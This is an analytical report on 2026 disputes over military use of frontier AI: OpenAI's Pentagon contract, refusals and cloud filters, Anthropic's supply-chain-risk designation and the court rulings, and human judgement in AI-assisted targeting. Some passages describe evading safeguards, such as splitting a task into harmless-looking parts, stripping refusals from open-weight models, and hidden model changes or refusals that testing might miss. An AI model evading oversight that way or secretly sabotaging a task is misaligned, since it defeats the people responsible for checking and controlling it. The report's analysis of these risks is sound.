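OpenAI relies instead on supplying its models only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The Decoder and Astral Codex Ten object that a drone can take instructions from a distant server, much as it can from a distant pilot. They are right that cloud deployment doesn't guarantee a human decision, but it does make the weapon worse, because an enemy can cut off the model by jamming the link. The restriction therefore has some value in a war against China and much less against an opponent with no jammers.

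The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without asking Congress. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the AI office to bring existing guidance into line with the new strategy and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements that are not in statute. A weapons directive would seem to qualify, although waiving it would be a much bigger step than waiving a paperwork requirement.

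OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. In the published text, only the sentence about testing cites a dated policy. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" with no date, and the opening clause refers to "applicable law". Mulligan has said that OpenAI intended the contract to mean the law at the time of signing. A lawyer consulted for Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that a contract would work that way. If the Pentagon dropped its demand for human judgement, OpenAI would have a reasonable argument that the old testing policy still applied, but only a weak one that the old policy on human control did.

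### Contract terms, refusals and filters

A major advantage of enforcing limits by contract is that the terms can refer to purposes. A contract can prohibit domestic surveillance even though surveillance can involve thousands of innocent-looking steps. But someone has to notice a breach before the terms can be enforced. OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement, as with any contract. By then the surveillance would already have happened, and a company that had just watched the Pentagon punish a competitor might hesitate to terminate.

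A trained refusal takes effect immediately and doesn't require anyone from the company to be watching. But the model has only the text it is given, and a table of phone coordinates doesn't show whether an agency bought it, seized it under a warrant or collected it in Syria. An officer can also split a job into parts, none of which looks alarming.

Refusals also cause trouble in legitimate work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described "commercial model behavior standards" that prevent its models from facilitating violence. A headquarters planning a lawful attack could hardly use a model that followed those standards strictly.

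Filters in the company's cloud can compare many requests over time, which makes them better at spotting a task split across several requests, and the company can update them without retraining the model. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", its name for the combined technical safeguards, and that running its own filters will let it check that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic had a similar arrangement. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), which draws partly on private sources, reports that the classified version of Claude came with refusals, filters that could block a request or flag it for later, and company engineers who could monitor queries. Thezvi does not know whether the contract guaranteed the engineers that access or the Pentagon just permitted it. OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including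 Anthropic's, but neither company has published enough for anyone to check.

These safeguards go beyond the law only if they block some lawful requests. Astral Codex Ten concludes that OpenAI's red lines could work only this way, and that Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has suggested they will. But blocking lawful requests is hard to reconcile with an order to buy models "free from usage policy constraints". If a filter stopped a lawful analysis of bought data, the Pentagon could complain that it was not getting the use it had paid for, and it is unclear from the published passage whether that complaint would succeed.

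The Pentagon has since gained another way to question a model's answers. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance that gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about outputs that may breach rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Officials may also ask about safeguards and content moderation. The guidance is about political bias, but an official who thought a model's refusal was ideological could try the same procedure.

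Users can remove the refusals and filters from an open-weight model, so these limits don't last long. The Pentagon has cleared Nvidia and Reflection for its classified networks partly to get open-weight models, according to *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open models often suit national security better because users can understand and adapt them.

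### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The phrase comes from a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with that number.

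OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, says the company never agreed to the phrase. He says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

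A clerical mistake is quite possible, but The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing it received is marked as a draft. The Pentagon's denial would still be true if the phrase had been in an earlier contract that a later one replaced, but OpenAI's would not. The final P00003 would settle the matter.

Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". OpenAI says that it does not supply "guardrails off" models to the Pentagon. The phrase could also mean something milder, that the military wanted a model that would discuss air strikes but still refuse to rank citizens by loyalty. The document fits either reading, because it gives no target rate and doesn't describe the requests that the model should accept. It shows that somebody in the Pentagon wanted refusals to be rare, about a month after Hegseth asked for much the same thing.

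### Elected government or the supplier

The Pentagon argues that decisions about force belong to people whom voters can remove, not to the unelected head of an AI company, and that a supplier's ban on a lawful use takes part of such a decision away from the government. If both claims are true, companies should leave the limits to the law. Both sides agree on much of this. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. Khlaaf, who is critical of these agreements, told The Intercept that it is worrying for corporations to make determinations in war that are a state's responsibility, including those about guardrails.

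At present, though, elected officials decide less than the phrase "elected government" suggests. The Pentagon writes the weapons policy, judges what is "appropriate" under it, and uses the weapons. Congress has not forbidden the military to analyse bought data about Americans with AI, but it has never voted to allow it.

The supplier's case starts with the freedom of a business to choose what it makes and sells. A developer also knows its model's faults better than the buyer does, and a legal use can still be unsafe or wrong. Finally, declining to supply something is not the same as commanding the army, since the government can buy elsewhere. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may choose contractors whose views are closer to its own, and he offered to help it move to one.

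A company's limits are weak if the government can turn to another supplier. In February, OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours. The Decoder thinks OpenAI and Google should have refused alongside Anthropic. More than 100 Google employees had asked their company for similar limits that week, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). A joint refusal would have been much more effective, but it would also have made the Pentagon's complaint much fairer, because a few private companies really would have decided what the military could do. When several good suppliers compete, one company's refusal is inconvenient for the government and may leave it with a somewhat worse product, but it's hard to see that as a threat to democratic control.

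Technical progress will also affect Anthropic's two exceptions differently. If models become reliable enough, the company's main objection to autonomous weapons disappears, while better models only make mass surveillance easier. Astral Codex Ten raises an objection to autonomous weapons that engineering cannot remove. Soldiers sometimes refuse an illegal order to shoot at protesters, but a robotic force that obeys automatically would not refuse.

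### OpenAI's July principles

OpenAI has tried to combine the two positions. On 8 July it published principles that also cover its existing Pentagon work. In the accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it argues that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

In its principles, OpenAI declines to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or uses that evade the law or oversight. Its definition of surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so monitoring that the government has authorised and limited might be acceptable. OpenAI also rules out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using that information to their disadvantage, which would prohibit most uses of a loyalty score.

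The principles are looser on weapons than the February red line. Appropriate judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use. The radar-hunting drone could meet that test. Targeting work gets "heightened scrutiny", but the principles do not generally ban it or offensive operations. They also do not repeat the promise to deploy only in the cloud.

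OpenAI says the February restrictions are consistent with the principles. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that the company still bars the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Both claims can be true only if "direct" has a fairly narrow meaning. OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to build up into "case law". It plans to share what it learns with its own staff, subject to secrecy rules, but makes no similar promise to the public.

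### Leaving it to Congress

A statute would answer the strongest objections on both sides. Elected legislators, who do not use the weapons, would write it, and it would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. Hegseth could not waive it by memorandum. OpenAI says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put such limits into the annual defence bill.

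The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which came largely from a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and makes it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It would also write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

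The draft would not ban the radar-hunting drone, but it would make the conditions on it much harder to remove. It is less specific about surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so it would do less about purchased data. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The committee gave much of the checking to the independent test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

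The bill then stalled. In July, the House narrowly passed its version and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats have since won both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and government surveillance, but the form of any law is still unclear.

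Passing a statute may be easier than enforcing it. War on the Rocks notes that the administration has responded to some provisions of the previous defence act by denying that Congress can limit its power, or by refusing to comply. Congress cannot send anyone to enforce a statute against the Pentagon, so it would have to withhold money, hold hearings or, in the extreme, impeach.

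## Whether a government may exclude a developer that refuses its terms

A government can respond in four ways to a supplier that refuses its terms. It can buy elsewhere, bar the supplier from its contracts, stop its contractors from using the supplier's product, or compel the supplier to deliver. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened or attempted all four against Anthropic, after the company refused to give up its two exceptions to the all-lawful-purposes clause. Two federal courts have reached different conclusions about whether the administration acted legally.

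### The power behind each response

A government agency needs no special legal power to buy from another developer. U.S. agencies choose their own suppliers, and a standard clause lets them end most federal contracts "for convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on almost every point, but she accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

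Agencies normally bar a company from contracts through debarment, a procedure in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The usual grounds are fraud or serious failure on an earlier contract, and the company gets notice and a chance to contest the case. Refusing a proposed term is not normally grounds for debarment.

Two other statutes deal with suppliers that endanger government computer systems, and the Pentagon used both. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the military's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology across the government. Under either statute, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier and keep its product out of the work that contractors do for the military. Neither gives the Pentagon control over a contractor's unrelated business. A shipbuilder might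 have to remove Claude from the software it writes for a warship's command system, but its accountants could probably keep using Claude for payroll.

The power to compel comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders, with criminal penalties for wilful refusal. It is unclear whether this would work for a frontier model. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less would be a new product. The Pentagon could reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and that it wants the existing model with a few lines removed from the contract. No court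 has ruled on this because the government never carried out the threat.

### The failed talks

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. From December, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording on the remaining two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both restrictions had applied since the Pentagon started using Claude. They were in place while the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and when it then cleared the company for top-secret work.

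Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since the Defense Production Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation would treat it as a danger. But a supplier can be both, as Germany learned with Russian gas. Still, if Hegseth really feared that Anthropic would tamper with its models, it would have been strange to force the company to keep delivering them.

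Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an announcement of the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud computing to both the military and Anthropic, to drop one of them.

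The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Hegseth signed designations under both statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network, and extended the ban to defence contractors.

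### Two courts and a split in the spring

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 act straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges under Section 3252 start in a trial court. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the company therefore challenged the Section 3252 designation in Lin's court in California, together with the two orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

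On 26 March Lin suspended all three until she could decide the case, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude. On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some harm that no later payment could repair. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran. They did not decide whether the designation was legal, so the two courts had not yet disagreed about the law.

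Contractors heard in early March that they had to get rid of Claude. After Lin's injunction, the administration let them and government staff keep using it, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. But the April order in Washington left in place a designation that still barred contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

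### Lin's decision for Anthropic

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Much of it concerns how Claude runs on a military network, because Michael's memo had described Anthropic as able to shut it off. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed copy of Claude is static and that the company cannot see what soldiers type into it, alter it or shut it down. A new version replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it.

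In thezvi's account of the classified Claude, filters could block a request and company engineers could monitor queries. The evidence before Lin conflicts with this account. According to that evidence, the military version's monitoring tool cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

By the summer the government had dropped its argument about a mid-operation shutdown. It argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes that testing would miss, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was trust, which, according to Michael's memo, the company had lost partly by behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

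In Lin's view, that sentence badly weakened the government's case. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no warning or hearing. She also found that the company did not fit Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The statute allows exclusion only when "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", but nothing in the government's files showed which milder measures it had considered. The government also admitted procedural errors. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

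### The D.C. Circuit's decision for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit heard the other case on 19 May. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" from the bench, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Her two colleagues were more worried about the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation over Henderson's dissent.

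The 2018 act is broader than Section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or control how it works, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a definition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude, whatever its motive. Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk and was willing to assume that the company had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

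The majority then considered what might happen in a war. An air-defence system might, for example, use Claude to decide which incoming missiles to shoot down first, and Claude might decline because no person was approving each shot. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system would "fail to engage", as MeriTalk reported. He added that Claude's restrictions had already stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

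The constitutional claims failed too. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. It also found that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The company was able to respond only after its exclusion had taken effect, but in the majority's view the urgency of a war excused the delay. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

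### How the majority's fear fits the facts

The known refusals are weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. The one Lin describes occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role. RedState, citing press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

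The phrase "able to enforce" also needs some care, because on the evidence before Lin, Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas was describing a change the company could make to a later version, and it certainly could, because training a model to refuse is routine. But a refusal that a company has announced in advance is about the easiest kind for a tester to find. An engineer can give the new version a simulated target and ask it to fire. The model would pass that test and then refuse in battle only if the company had deliberately hidden the refusal. That would be sabotage in the ordinary sense of the word, without relying on a dictionary definition, but the majority did not accuse Anthropic of it.

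In May, Katsas and Rao came close to making a better argument for the majority. Anthropic trains Claude on broad principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm, and nobody can list in advance every case in which such a model will refuse. A test with a thousand scenarios might miss a crucial one. That is a good reason to be careful about putting any language model in an air-defence system.

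Anthropic's control over its product is a poor reason to single it out. OpenAI, which took over much of the work, also runs its own safeguards, so it arranges, operates and controls its product at least as much. OpenAI did accept the clause, which gives the Pentagon stronger grounds to complain if a filter blocks a lawful task, but that is not much help to an officer whose system has just stopped.

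### How the dissent fits the statute

Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop covert interference, such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building limits into its own product was different. She warned that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

Some of the wording counts against her reading. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where Section 3252 has "adversary", so Katsas and Rao could fairly conclude that it wanted a wider law. But judges usually read a catch-all at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and sabotage, malicious code and data theft have much in common. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described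 the threats it had in mind.

The majority's reading is also very hard to limit, since every company controls how its product works. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider becomes a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The Pentagon would presumably never designate a supplier over an unpaid bill, but the law's limits would then depend on the Pentagon's restraint.

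Henderson's view doesn't fully answer the military worry, because a refusal halts a mission even if the supplier disclosed the limit. But disclosure lets the buyer plan around the limit or choose another product, and the Pentagon could always have done either. Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Henderson seems to have the better reading of the 2018 act. Katsas is right that elected leaders should weigh the risks of military AI, but they could have done that by changing suppliers.

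The two courts disagree most directly about motive, and the evidence is mixed. On 24 February Hegseth tied his threat only to the contract clause, and Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without being penalized. Both facts support the majority. But Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the press. Anthropic's refusal of the clause could explain why the Pentagon wanted the company out of military systems, but it does much less to explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to cut off the company's trade with firms that also sell to the military. Those broader measures were before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit, so the rulings conflict less in their practical results than in their reasoning.

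### What happened to Claude

The orders of February and March quickly hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that if the measures stood, it expected to lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

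Since September, contractors have had to take the designation seriously again. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that contractors whose contracts include the clauses based on the 2018 act may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. This includes indirect use, which is harder to deal with. For example, a programmer may have used Claude a year ago to write some of the code in a logistics system. Trade associations told Lin in the spring that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contain Claude's output.

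Removing Claude from the classified networks took about as long as planned. The 180-day period ended on 1 September, and Michael said that month that most classified work had already moved to other developers. Claude therefore stayed in use, during a war, for roughly half a year after Hegseth called it a security risk. A buyer who feared sabotage might still have chosen a phase-out, because removing a model from working systems during a war has dangers of its own, so the delay does not prove, as Anthropic's supporters claim, that nobody really feared sabotage.

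The government's interest in Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, is harder to reconcile with the designation. In April, Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos for cyber defence, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying the model around the same time. The D.C. Circuit's majority considered such cooperation too limited to matter, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that description at odds with the facts.

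Civilian agencies may use Claude because Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban still stands. They have continued to use it under an agreement that Anthropic reached in October with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government. Neither statute prevents the Pentagon from treating Claude as a threat while other departments rely on it, since each agency head judges the risk to that agency's own systems.

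### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. It argued that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A week later 17 former security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They warned that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing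 Bid* (2026).

Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, but a dissent and a conflicting decision in California improve Anthropic's chances. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote.

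Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to review exclusions under the 2018 act, so its September reading of "manipulate" applies to every supplier in the country unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. A developer in Texas or California that refuses a Pentagon clause next year could not ask its local appeals court for a different reading.

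## Human judgement when a model advises on targets and escalation

The judges who upheld Anthropic's exclusion worried about a model that declines to fire because nobody approved the shot. Most critics of military AI worry about the opposite, that a system will attack without anyone really deciding to. The Pentagon's usual answer is that a human is always "in the loop". How much that protects anyone depends on what the person sees and how long they have to think.

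### What the Pentagon requires of people

Engineers call a person "in the loop" if a system cannot attack until that person acts, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Neither term specifies how much the person must understand, so an officer who clicks "approve" every minute without reading anything is still in the loop.

Directive 3000.09, the policy that would allow the radar-hunting drone, sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but does not require a person in the loop. The original 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.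 DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but again left "appropriate levels" undefined, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. American diplomats have defended the vagueness as flexibility. A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles has a few seconds to fire, so a person can do little more than switch it on, whereas a planned strike on a building in a city leaves hours for thought. Flexibility is therefore reasonable, but an undefined standard also makes violations hard to prove. The directive is firmer on procedure. It requires testing and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

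The directive applies to weapons, and software that only suggests a target to an officer is not generally considered a weapon. Such software falls mostly under the military's ordinary targeting procedures, though it probably now plays a part in far more attacks than autonomous weapons do.

### The rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which accuses America's competitors of "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum's instructions for the directive mention the chain of command and the responsibilities of commanders, but not human judgement.

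A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to warn that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The stalled Senate defence bill contains a provision by Mark Kelly, another Democrat, to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

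The Pentagon had not published a new directive by late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that relays the Washington Post's reporting. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest known public version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a modest update to the definitions because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

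In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human-in-the-loop systems "in which a human initiates actions". It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop. A new chapter adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

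A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both claims can be true, but someone still has to decide which decisions are critical.

American diplomats have also resisted an international rule. In September, according to the Post's anonymous sources, American and Russian negotiators in Geneva removed several provisions from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, including one that would have required a person to review any AI-selected target before an attack. The State Department did not reply to the Post's questions. In November more than 120 countries met again, and nearly 100 wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Israel and Russia objected, and because the forum requires unanimity, the countries agreed only to keep talking for two years, according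 to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

### Summarising, recommending and directing

What "human judgement" means in practice depends on the model's job. Suppose an army suspects its enemy of hiding a missile launcher in a warehouse.

A model used for summarising might read forty reports and write a paragraph on why a launcher is probably in a particular building. Its worst error is likely to be an omission, such as leaving out the only report that half the building is now a clinic. An officer can catch this by reading the sources, but the summary was meant to save the officer from reading them.

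A model might put a warehouse third on a list of targets and propose a particular bomb, which gives the officer a default answer to accept or reject. Spotting a launcher is only part of the decision to attack, because the law of war also requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. A model can propose a judgement on each of these requirements, but the commander is legally responsible for the attack.

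Software directs a weapon when it picks the target or guides the final attack without a person approving that step. Today this software is mostly small vision programs rather than frontier models, because it has to run on the weapon itself. Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last 500 metres, usually towards something a pilot has already chosen. In two recent cases, drones may have chosen their own targets. A Ukrainian developer claims that ten drones cut off from their operators found and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves, but the only evidence is the developer's word. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July apparently had no antenna for receiving orders, though this is an inference from the wreckage.

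The limits in developers' contracts focus on directing weapons, but language models mostly summarise and recommend. Summarising is closer to recommending than it looks, because a summary that leaves out every doubt about a warehouse being considered as a target will lead most readers to the same conclusion as a recommendation to bomb it.

### From imagery to a list of targets

The Maven Smart System is a platform that Palantir built around Project Maven's truck detectors. It handles every step from raw intelligence to an approved attack. The Pentagon keeps the details of the wartime version secret, but public demonstrations and interviews with its users show the steps fairly clearly.

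The system first takes in satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports. Vision programs then search the images and mark objects such as vehicles, aircraft and launchers. These programs are useful mainly because they are quick. In 2024 soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg that people correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

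The platform then maps the detections alongside everything else known about the place. For the warehouse, an analyst might see a vehicle that the vision program has marked as a launcher, a radio signal from the same street last night and a two-year-old report on who owns the building. A language model is most obviously useful at this stage, because much intelligence is text. It can pull names, dates and places out of thousands of reports, and an analyst can ask it in plain English what else has happened on that street.

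If the evidence looks good, the analyst nominates the warehouse as a target, which opens a file on it. Staff should then check the location against a list of protected places such as hospitals, estimate how many civilians an attack would harm and, in many cases, consult a lawyer. These checks rely on records that someone has to keep up to date.

The software then helps rank the warehouse against other targets and match it with an available aircraft, missile or gun. A language model can draft these options and the reasons for them. The commander sees a list, or a row of digital cards, and approves or rejects each entry. After an attack, a language model can also help analysts judge the damage from new images and reports.

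By the time the commander decides whether to approve the warehouse as a target, a model may have helped to find the evidence, summarise it and rank the target. Other people or systems have already chosen most of the information the commander sees.

Maven helps people work faster. One officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off on about 80 targets an hour with it, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

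### What is known about the Iran war

The war produced the first substantial public evidence of a frontier model being used in a major campaign. As it began, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. This was within hours of Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products. A few days later, the Washington Post reported that Claude, used within Maven, had suggested hundreds of targets with their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

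Officials have confirmed less. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that his forces were using several advanced AI tools to sift through data, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when, but he did not name a product. However, the Pentagon needed about half a year to move its classified work off Claude, and several news organisations have independently reported Claude's use in the war. That use is safe to treat as established, though the details come from anonymous sources.

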